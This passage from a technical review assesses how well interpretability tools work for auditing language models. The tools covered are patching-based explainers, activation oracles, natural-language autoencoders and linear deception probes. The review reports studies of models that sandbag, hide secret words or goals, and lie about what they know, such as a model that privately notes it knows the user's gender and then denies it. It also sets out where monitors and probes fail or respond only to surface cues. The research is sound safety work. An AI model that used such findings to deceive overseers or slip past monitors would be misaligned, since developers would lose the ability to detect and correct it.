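In the example, T is 0 under the first hypothesis and 3 under the second. Kadu and colleagues applied the test to published pairs of heads in GPT-2's circuit for the name task. In the median run, T was typically 2.62% of the later head's usual effect, and it was also small in a replication on 24 new prompts. Researchers who reused single-head measurements in this circuit were therefore nearly right on average, though the largest deviation within a run was typically about 17%. The result covers one circuit in a small model. It also leaves out any influence of the earlier head on the later head's output, because the experimenters forced that output.

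### From single effects to a circuit

Zhang, Zheng and Wang point out that low error on individual effects does not imply that the selected components together reproduce the behaviour. For example, patching heads one at a time can give two redundant heads scores of zero, but a circuit that left out both would fail. Averaging can also hide components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues found some components that mattered only for a particular name and so had a small average effect over many prompts.

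*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a higher standard for claims about circuits. Patching the circuit should restore the behaviour, removing it should destroy the behaviour, a simpler replacement for it should preserve the behaviour, and the effect should carry over to new examples. Guided-AP's accuracy scores measure none of these, so a researcher who chooses components with Guided-AP still has to intervene on all of them together.

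## Language models trained to predict or describe a model's internals

Guided-AP uses exact patches on some prompts to correct its estimates on others. Researchers can also train a model on thousands of audit results to predict the next result without running the audit. They call this amortization because it spreads the work of the original audits over every later prediction.

### Amortized explanation

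Let q be a question about a model M, such as what happens to its answer if a certain activation changes, and let T(M, q) be the audit's result. The explainer assigns a probability to each possible result, and training minimises

L = −average over q of log p(T(M, q) | q).

An explainer's loss on a question is 0.11 if it gives the audit's result a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives it a probability of 0.1. Suppose an audit takes c units of compute, a prediction takes d, and training the explainer requires N audits plus a training run that takes F. The explainer makes up for the compute used to train it after (Nc + F) / (c − d) questions, but never does if a prediction takes as much compute as an audit.

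The method predates its use on language models. FastSHAP (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2022) predicts Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features according to the average difference each feature makes when added to subsets of the others. With 20 features, an exact calculation must consider about a million subsets. FastSHAP trains a network to output all 20 values in one pass.

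Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, trained such predictors on cheap, noisy labels in place of exact ones. Suppose each label is the true value y plus an error ε that averages zero for every input. The predictor f then has an expected squared error of

average of (f − y − ε)² = average of (f − y)² + average of ε².

The last term does not depend on f, so the noise slows learning but leaves the best predictor unchanged. But if the labels for some kind of component are always 0.1 too high, the predictor learns to be 0.1 too high as well. Gradient estimates have systematic errors like this, which makes them risky as training labels.

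A learned explanation can also score well by encoding the answer instead of the reasons for it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes this failure in explainers that select a few input features and score well if a second model can predict the label from those features alone. Such an explainer could select the top-left pixel of every cat picture and the bottom-right pixel of every dog picture. The second model could then name the animal every time from the pixel's position, although neither pixel shows any part of an animal. Training on measured causal effects avoids this problem because the training target is the result of an experiment.

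### Turning patching results into training labels

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a paper first released in November 2025, trained language models on the results of activation patching. They used CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements, and produced each training example as follows:

1. Take a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of permitted answers that includes France and Italy, and a second prompt that differs only in the city, such as Rome.
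2. Run the model on the Rome prompt and save its activations at one token. Average them over a block of eight or nine neighbouring layers, a quarter of the model.
3. Run the model on the Paris prompt, with that average in place of the original activation at the same token in every layer of the block.
4. Write the result as a sentence. Either the most likely output would change, for example to "Italy", or it would remain unchanged from "France".

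The explainer receives the Paris prompt, the token, the layers and the patched-in vector, which Li and colleagues insert as if it were a word embedding. It must then produce the sentence. The label records only the top answer, so a patch that cuts the lead of "France" over "Italy" from 6 logits to 0.1 is labelled as no change. Putting one averaged vector into eight or nine layers is also cruder than ordinary patching and more likely to produce a state that no real prompt would.

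Most patches leave the answer unchanged, but patches at a few combinations of token and layer almost always change it. An explainer could score well by memorising those combinations. Li and colleagues therefore sampled roughly equal numbers of patches that did and did not change the answer, and limited how often any one combination appeared.

### What the explainer learned

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Exact match requires the whole sentence to be right. The F1 score measures only how well the explainer predicted whether there was a change, averaged over the changed and unchanged cases.

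| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Exact match | Changed or not (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without the activation | 59.9% | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 24.4 |

Li and colleagues take the ten-point gap between Qwen and Llama as support for their privileged-access hypothesis that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. Llama also predicted its own patching results more accurately than Qwen predicted them (48.6% against 41.7%).

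In the second row of the table, Qwen beat a Llama explainer that saw the activation, even though Qwen did not see it. This suggests a less interesting reason for the gap. A copy of Qwen has the same factual knowledge and the same tendencies in choosing among options, so it can often predict Qwen's answer from the prompt, without access to the internal state.

A simple rule would also do nearly as well as the trained explainer. Li and colleagues publish counts of changed and unchanged results for Llama-3.1-8B by layer block and kind of token (the subject, the relation, or one of the answer options). The rule would guess the more common outcome in the training data for each combination, treating the original answer's option as a separate kind of token. These 16 guesses would have an F1 score of about 74 on the test data. The trained Llama explainer scored 77.5, and 73.9 without the activation.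 The balancing therefore weakened the shortcut but did not remove it.

The explainer also doesn't save compute on a single patch. Making the patch takes about one run of an 8-billion-parameter model, and running the explainer takes one run of an equally large model on a longer prompt. A gradient estimate covers every component in three passes.

Amortization makes more sense for another of their tasks, describing the kind of text that activates a given feature. The audit for this task runs the model on many texts and uses a second model to score candidate descriptions. When trained on under 1% of the available features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores. The fully trained explainer's descriptions predicted activations slightly better than the labels it had learned from (a correlation of 0.45 against 0.43), which would be expected if much of the error in the labels was noise. Privileged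 access was not strictly necessary, since Llama-3-8B, a close relative with similar activations, explained Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself.

In a third task, the prompt was a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicted what the model would answer without the hint. Qwen was right about itself 83.4% of the time, against 58.1% for Llama. Such predictions could be useful because models often follow a hint without mentioning it. But a copy of Qwen can also work out Qwen's answer by attempting the question without the hint, so the result is again weak evidence of access to internal mechanisms.

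### A gate with one error in three

An exact match of 64% means that more than a third of the predictions are wrong. Suppose a company uses such an explainer to screen 1,000 proposed changes to a model, of which 50 are harmful, and the explainer misjudges a third of both the harmful and the harmless changes. It would flag 33 harmful and 317 harmless changes for a full audit, about a third of the total. Of the 650 changes it lets through, 17 would be harmful. Screening would therefore only halve the rate of harmful changes among those approved without a full audit, from 5% to 2.6%.

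If the gate only has to detect whether the output changes, the error rate is closer to one in five. It would then let through 770 changes, of which 10 (1.3%) would be harmful. Both figures assume that the error rates carry over from the test, which used facts from the same collection as the training data and left the model under study unchanged. Li and colleagues write that such descriptions "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques in high-stakes scenarios".

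### Looking up the sensitivities of similar inputs

Wiest, Ariq and Chowdhury (2026), in *Kernelized Parameter Sensitivity Atlases for Amortized Conditional Interpretability*, amortize gradients without training an explainer. For each of several hundred or thousand source inputs, they run a backward pass and record what share of the output's sensitivity lies in each group of parameters. If g_m(x) is the gradient for group m on input x, its share is

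s_m(x) = ‖g_m(x)‖² / Σ_k ‖g_k(x)‖².

The estimate for a new input is a weighted average of the stored shares, with more weight on source inputs that resemble the new one, so it requires no backward pass. For example, if a group's share was 0.4 on a source image weighted 0.75 and 0.2 on another weighted 0.25, the estimate is 0.35.

The tests covered models for images, time series and proteins, but not language models. One experiment switched off the features that the atlas ranked highest for each image and measured the drop in the classifier's score for the correct class. Ranking features by each image's gradient worked best, and the atlas achieved 81% of that method's improvement over a baseline that used one fixed ranking for all images. On proteins, the corresponding figure was 68%. The atlas processed 2,041 images a second, compared with 551 for the gradient method, and used about a tenth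 of the memory.

Building the atlas saves compute overall only after about 15,000 queries, not counting some of the set-up. But that figure is for an atlas with 1,600 source images, while the 81% comes from one with 6,400. The larger atlas needs four times as many backward passes, so it probably saves compute only after closer to 60,000 queries.

If the similarity measure cannot distinguish two inputs that depend on different features, the atlas gives both the same average. Adding more source inputs does not fix this error. Wiest and colleagues separate it from the error caused by having too few similar sources, which does shrink as the atlas grows. They leave distribution shift as an open problem. The atlas also approximates a gradient, so it shares the gradient's errors on large interventions.

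### Transferring circuits from a smaller model

Another way to reuse earlier work is to find a circuit in a small model and predict the corresponding circuit in a larger one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, start with a list s of importance scores for the small model's attention heads and MLPs. They multiply it by a learned matrix W to get scores for the large model, then squash each score into a number m_j between 0 and 1. To test the prediction, they run the large model with each component's activation set to

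m_j × (clean activation) + (1 − m_j) × (corrupted activation).

Training adjusts W so that the output matches the clean run while the m_j stay small on average. This requires many runs of the large model, so it saves compute only if researchers reuse W for many tasks.

Shao and colleagues measure how much of the behaviour a circuit preserves, averaged over circuit sizes. The table shows their best transfer results on multiple-choice questions and the result of scoring the large model directly with a gradient method. The last column shows the share of the gap between a random mapping and direct scoring that the transfer closed.

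| Small → large model | Random mapping | Transfer | Direct scoring | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report a recovery of 27.8% for the Qwen pair, but they divide the transfer score by the direct score without subtracting the baseline. A random mapping would recover 23% by the same calculation. Transfer matched direct scoring only for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, where direct scoring worked poorly. This match still has some practical value, because the transferred circuits averaged 0.44 over six tasks that W was not trained on, compared with 0.38 for direct scoring.

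They also tried training W to reproduce the large model's gradient scores instead of its behaviour under intervention. The average fell from between 0.38 and 0.45 with the main method to between 0.31 and 0.33, depending on how closely the training tasks resembled the test task. This fits the earlier point about labels with systematic errors.

### Explainers that learn without interventions

Li and colleagues' explainers can only answer the kinds of questions for which someone has run experiments. Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders are more flexible because their training requires no causal measurements.

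An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples whose answers they already knew, such as the contents of a system prompt or the words next to the token where they saved the activation. To give the oracle an activation h, they add it to the oracle's own activation r at a placeholder token, rescaled to the same length:

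r + ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖.

The user then asks a question in ordinary English, such as "What is the secret word?" The training answers are facts about the text the model has processed, so a correct answer shows only what information the activation contains, as a high probe score does.

The natural-language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not even need known answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the reason for the design, which is that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can grade a description directly. Training instead relies on the reconstruction, with this reward for a description z:

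reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

where ĥ(z) is the activation that the second network rebuilds from the description, and both vectors have length 1. The reconstruction is thus a proxy for the truth of the description, and training puts optimization pressure on it.

### Confabulation

False claims in the descriptions from natural-language autoencoders did not become less common during training. There was reason to expect that this pressure would make the descriptions more truthful, because deleting true claims from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones did.

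Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that confabulations become more common. The researchers used a language model as a judge in two tests. In the first, the judge received only the description and answered questions about the original text or the model's behaviour. In the second, it also received the text, split the description into single claims, and checked whether the text supported each one.

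The four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models did well on the first test. The judge, given only the description, picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. On the second test, the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders, the descriptions became more useful as the reconstruction improved, but false claims and writing faults also increased.

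One of their examples shows how a description can be both useful and false. The text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis and later as Tracy Ellzell. A wrong name can help the reconstruction if it resembles the right one. An auditor can therefore put some trust in the gist of a description but very little in its details.

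The 76% to 93% probably overstates the problem somewhat. The judge counts a claim as unsupported if the text does not state or imply it, but a model may infer something the text leaves out, and a description that reports this inference would be right about the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) uses a cleaner test. It fills in fixed templates for a story and a marketplace, so the true content of every activation is known exactly and no judge is needed.

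Part of the trouble is that the reward ignores some true statements. For a given description, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation points left, right, up or down with equal probability. The statement "it is horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The error is 2 with or without the statement, so training gives no credit for it.

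Lek and colleagues therefore give the second network both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and have it remove the noise. Knowing that the direction is horizontal now helps, because it rules out the vertical directions that the noisy copy leaves open. On Google's Gemma-3-12B, this change cut the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% with about the same usefulness. The share fell to 72% and 73% on the other two models, so most claims still failed the check on all three.

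*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects to the criterion itself, arguing that a description can single out an activation without explaining it. As in the failure with the cat and dog pixels, one network only has to pass another enough information to get a good score. A study by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, cited by Lek and colleagues, supports the objection. In it, autoencoders trained from different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, although their descriptions differed in plausibility.

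### Concept-specific blind spots

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training a new activation oracle on a fine-tuned model's activations can make the oracle miss exactly what the fine-tuning added.

They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without ever naming it. They then trained oracles on these copies' activations, using the same questions and answers each time, and asked each oracle to name the secret words. The table shows the results for copies that were trained only on the word game and would give hints.

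| Oracle trained on | Names the exact word | Names the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle's blind spot depends on which model it was trained on. When a model had two secret words, leaf and moon, the oracle trained on a leaf model gave leaf a low probability and moon a much higher one. The oracle trained on a moon model did the reverse. For copies that refused to give hints, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

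Even when the oracle failed to name the secret word, a linear probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify it well above chance. Bersia and Gaintseva found that removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 alone restored more of the correct word's probability than removing it from other layers. Perhaps the secret word left a constant trace in all the training activations, whatever the question, and the oracle learned to ignore it. A hidden goal that affects everything a model does could leave the same kind of trace.

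The experiment covers five words and one base model, so the size of the effect with other words or models is unknown. A developer can easily guard against the effect by keeping the oracle that was trained on the original model and comparing its answers with the new oracle's.

### Whether an oracle's confidence means anything

A gate needs a confidence score as well as an answer. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of getting that score from four oracles. They tested each method on each oracle with 6,000 samples, combining 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the model and three phrasings of the question to the oracle.

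The simplest way to measure the oracle's confidence is to ask for it on a scale from 0 to 100. Another is to sample 20 answers and use the share that agree with the most common one. A third, forced choice, gives the oracle all 20 candidate words and compares the probabilities it assigns to them. AUROC here measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, forced choice | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, forced choice |
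|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence is not a useful guide to whether their answers are correct. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and across the four oracles, stated confidence differed from the true share of correct answers by 56 to 78 percentage points on average. In one pair of samples, Qwen3.6-27B's stated confidence was 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement-based confidence was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

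Forced choice works better than free text partly because most wrong free-text answers are generic words such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of those cases, the oracle gave the correct word the highest probability when its answers were restricted to the list. For every oracle, at least 90% of the most confident half of forced choices were correct.

An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list. If the true answer is missing from the candidates, forced choice still picks one of them, and the probabilities still add up to 1. Agreement among sampled answers is then the better option, and Torrielli and colleagues found that five known secret words were enough to tune the sampling. But an oracle that consistently makes the same mistake will also score high, so answers with high scores are the ones to check first, and they still need checking.

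### Findings in audits

Despite these faults, auditors have used the tools to find things they missed when reading a model's output. Karvonen and colleagues report that activation oracles matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks, including in settings unlike their training data. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural-language autoencoders to audit Claude, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a safety test, though it had not said so in its output. The invented experiment in Anthropic's September system card is another example. In each case the description gave auditors something specific to investigate, which is much easier for a proxy than certifying that there is nothing to find.

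Oracles have done less well on other safety-related tests. Torrielli and colleagues cite a study by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the autoencoder's descriptions on three auditing tasks: revealing knowledge missing from the model's output, showing whether a hint had misled the model, and exposing an undisclosed fabrication. Performance on every test improved early in training, but some results got worse with longer training. A developer who trained until reconstruction stopped improving could therefore end up with a worse auditing tool. Bazzani and Mossing improved the results by giving the autoencoder activations from several layers and positions and by reducing false claims.

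In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) asked whether someone reading a description could tell a true account of the model's processing from closely matched false ones. One question was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe, a small classifier trained for this one purpose, could find this information in the activation, but language models that read the description recovered little of it. They still recovered less than the probe when given an activation oracle's answer instead of the description.

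## Probes for deception and what they respond to

In Denamganaï's tests, the linear probe that did better than written descriptions had learned one narrow task from labelled examples. Researchers build deception probes the same way. These probes take little compute, which makes them attractive as gates, but they may respond to some feature other than deception that happened to distinguish the honest examples from the deceptive ones.

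### Building a probe from paired prompts

Much recent work starts from a probe that Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, published in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to build one:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it into a chat as the model's answer, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
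3. Save the activations at one layer for every token of the answer except the last five.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell from these activations which instruction came first.

The answer has the same words in both cases, so the classifier cannot use them to tell the cases apart. Leaving out the last five tokens also hides whether the statement is true, because after "The blue whale is the", the next word could still be "largest" or "smallest".

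Apollo's probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The lab also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it left the AUROC unchanged but lowered the detection rate to 73.2%, so a gate built on the probe would miss about 27% of deceptive responses.

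### One general probe or many specific ones

Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten sets of honest and deceptive responses from Gemma-2-9B. With Apollo's prompts, the probes averaged an AUROC of only 0.689. On one set, in which the model was under pressure to lie about facts, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing.

The researchers trained 2,000 probes to find out which design choices matter. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts in the training statements and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied, and the researchers tried only three layers on Gemma.

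They then wrote new prompt pairs, including one for each of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies.

| Probe | Basis for choosing it | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's prompts | Fixed in advance | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | 150 separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each set | Results on the test set itself | 0.797 |

One general probe therefore gains 0.032, and matched probes could gain 0.108. The second figure is an upper bound because the researchers chose each winner after seeing its test results. If 16 probes are equally good and each measured AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest-scoring probe will look about 0.05 better than it is, on average. A company monitoring a live model also has no labelled test set for choosing a probe, and may not know which type of deception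 to expect.

Luck doesn't explain all of the gain. When Natarajan and colleagues split each set in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated scenarios for each of the 16 types of deception. For 12 of the types, the matching probe beat the one trained on Apollo's prompts. But these scenarios were an easy test because they told the model which kind of deception to use, much as the training prompts had.

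Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes detect the intent to deceive. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the probes may have learned to recognise what the instruction said, since attention heads carry information about it to later tokens. In one example, a model had instructions to protect Boeing's reputation, even by leaving out information. It answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe with Apollo's prompts flagged the answer as deceptive.

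### When the text gives the answer away

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this explanation on probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. When the researchers filtered out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. They also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias (0.74 in the unfiltered tests) and 0.51 for sandbagging (0.89 in the unfiltered tests).

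When a system prompt tells a model to get chemistry questions wrong, the model must carry that instruction into its answer to comply, so the answer's activations contain a trace of it. A probe that detects this trace will separate sandbagging from honest effort almost perfectly, but reading the system prompt would work just as well. If a model sandbags because of its training, there is no such instruction to detect. Developers most need a probe in this case, and an AUROC of 0.51 is no better than guessing.

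Probes for other properties have the same weakness. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test respond mostly to the layout typical of benchmark questions. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed, and the study describes the probes as keyword counters. The drop shows that the probes depend on vocabulary, but losing the keywords alone would have lowered the AUROC only to about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probes ranked almost every pair of malicious and benign examples in the wrong order, so the remaining text must still have contained a strong signal that pointed the other way.

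A fair test compares the probe with a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text or the model's outputs. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) made this comparison for a probe that predicts whether a model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics questions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a predictor based on the model's uncertainty about its output. The difference was well within the margin of error.

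### Perfect transfer with one template

In *Rift*, Nyoma (June 2026) reported a deception probe that transferred perfectly between geography, science and history. The training data covered 12 facts from each subject, and a probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two.

Every prompt that asked for a lie used the same template, which began by inviting the model to play a fiction game, while every honest prompt was a short, direct question. A program that searched the prompt for the words "fiction game" would also have scored 1.000 on all three subjects. In the one transfer tested layer by layer, the probe scored at least 0.965 at every layer, as one would expect if it responded to the wording of the prompt. Nyoma acknowledges that the template may explain the result.

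Nyoma also ran a stricter test, with a second template in which the model bluffs to win a game. Probes trained on one template and tested on the other averaged an AUROC of 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 across families. This is better evidence that some of the signal concerns deception. However, when Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length as the others, transfer from a Qwen model to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, perhaps because Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to padding. Success on new subjects is weak evidence that a probe detects deception if the same feature still gives the lies away.

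The training labels can be ambiguous too. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained a model to report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true number and the expected answer always match with an ally and always differ with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be tracking either one. A probe for the true number trained this way had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, which looks as if the model had learned to hide the truth. Another probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. But the prompt stated the number, so the second probe may simply have detected a copy of it.

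### Choosing directions that generalize

A linear probe measures activations along one direction, given by its weights. Yoo and Skapars looked for directions that still work in new settings in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026). They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-played deception and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They first found the 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. For each component, a language model read the examples with the highest and lowest values, described how they differed and rated how well that difference would generalize. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components with the top rating and trained a probe on those alone.

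| Probe trained on role-played deception | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen using test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row is another upper bound, because the selection used labelled examples from the test setting. The descriptions closed 78% of the gap between the first and last rows for insider trading, (0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706), and 25% for sandbagging. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily generalized no better than the full activations did. So part of the failure to generalize comes from the choice of direction, since activations on the new material contain information that the original probe doesn't use.

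### The same denial from two models

Probes can also detect lies that the text does not reveal. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of situation. They then compared two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so only its denial is a lie. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but the probe still distinguished the two models with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%.

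This result contrasts sharply with an earlier one from Cooney and colleagues. A few months before, they trained models to hold a secret and deny it, and used the models' written reasoning to verify that they knew the truth. One model wrote in its reasoning, "I do know the user is female," and then told the user it had no such information. On these models, two earlier kinds of detector, including Apollo's probe, had balanced accuracies (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.50 and 0.52. A probe that Cooney and colleagues trained on follow-up questions such as "Did you lie?" reached 0.65. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes work well in the same setting, likely because they used a larger, more varied training set and probes that combine many layers and tokens.

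Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on agents that secretly pursue a second task. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. But the agents had instructions to pursue the second task. Activations can carry traces of such instructions, which may have helped the probe, while the monitors could not see the system prompt. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the probe would detect an agent that chose the second task itself.

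The hidden-goal result is harder to explain by leakage, but it does not establish what the probe detected. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model that says something false may be playing a role, giving a trained response without any plan, or sincerely accepting a false premise in its prompt. A probe that works on such examples may not work on a model that deceives its developers to reach a goal of its own.

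### Readable and used

A property can be readable from a model's activations but unused, meaning that changing the information there would not change the model's behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented places. The average difference between the two groups' activations also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the model's activations made the model refuse even less often. For a choice of output format, by contrast, a single direction both predicted the model's behaviour and controlled it.

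The best token position for detecting deception can also differ from the best one for changing it. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, studied Llama-3.1-70B when it had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to. Probes on the response tokens had an AUROC of 0.981, compared with 0.604 for probes on the last prompt token. But directions taken from that last prompt token were the most effective for steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the model's activations as it generates text. Subtracting one turned 86% of fabricated answers into honest ones. Random directions of the same size did so 35% of the time, so a steering result means little without that comparison.

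### Removing what the probe found

Steering tests whether a push along a direction is enough to change behaviour. A removal test asks whether the model depends on the information already there. The basic version deletes the part of an activation h that lies along the probe's direction w, scaled to length 1:

h′ = h − (h·w)w.

If removing the probe's direction changes behaviour more than removing a random direction does, the behaviour is sensitive to the probe's direction. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which introduced tests of this kind for language models, found that a property can be easy to read from the activations and still be unimportant for the model's predictions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) adds that restoring the removed information should restore performance. Another option is to patch only the component along the probe's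 direction, using its value from a different prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as a test of whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

Deleting the one direction a probe reads often leaves the same information elsewhere in the activation. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates this with an activation that contains the same value y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first number, the removal leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still find y in the second. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first number and doesn't change if it uses the second, so neither outcome shows whether the model needs y. In Jiang's experiments on small sequence models, probes retrained after the removal recovered their original accuracy in every case checked.

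The solution is to keep removing directions until no linear probe does better than chance, and to compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this reduced accuracy on the task by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Some representations that had looked irrelevant when only one direction was removed turned out to account for most of the models' performance on the task. The method still misses information that only a nonlinear probe could find.

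Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a removal test on a probe more closely related to deception. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They then compared the 200 features closest to the probe's direction with the 200 features to which the model's answer was most sensitive, as measured by a gradient. Only 22 features were in both groups.

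| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The model's answers depend on this direction, but most of the features that the probe's weights rank highly have little effect. Ranking features by the gradient alone worked no better, and removing the top 16 changed only 5.4% of answers. Unlike attribution patching, this ranking ignored how strongly each feature was active. Removing features chosen by combining the probe's weights with the features' activity changed 17.6% of answers.

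When the features were removed, most of the answers that changed went from "true" to "false", regardless of the facts, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues describe this as control over the output, not a restoration of honesty. By Jiang's argument, the 18.1% figure may understate how much the model relies on information about truth, because other directions may contain copies of it.

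Two equally reasonable ways to find a direction can give opposite results in a removal test. The forum post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* compares a direction computed as the difference between two groups' averages with one taken from the weights of a trained classifier. In Gemma-2, removing the classifier's direction reduced refusals, but removing the difference in averages increased them by 3 percentage points. After the author corrected the second direction for variation unrelated to refusal, removing it reduced refusals by 17 points. A removal test may therefore fail because the researcher chose a poor direction, even if the model uses the property.

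### When a detector does not need to be causal

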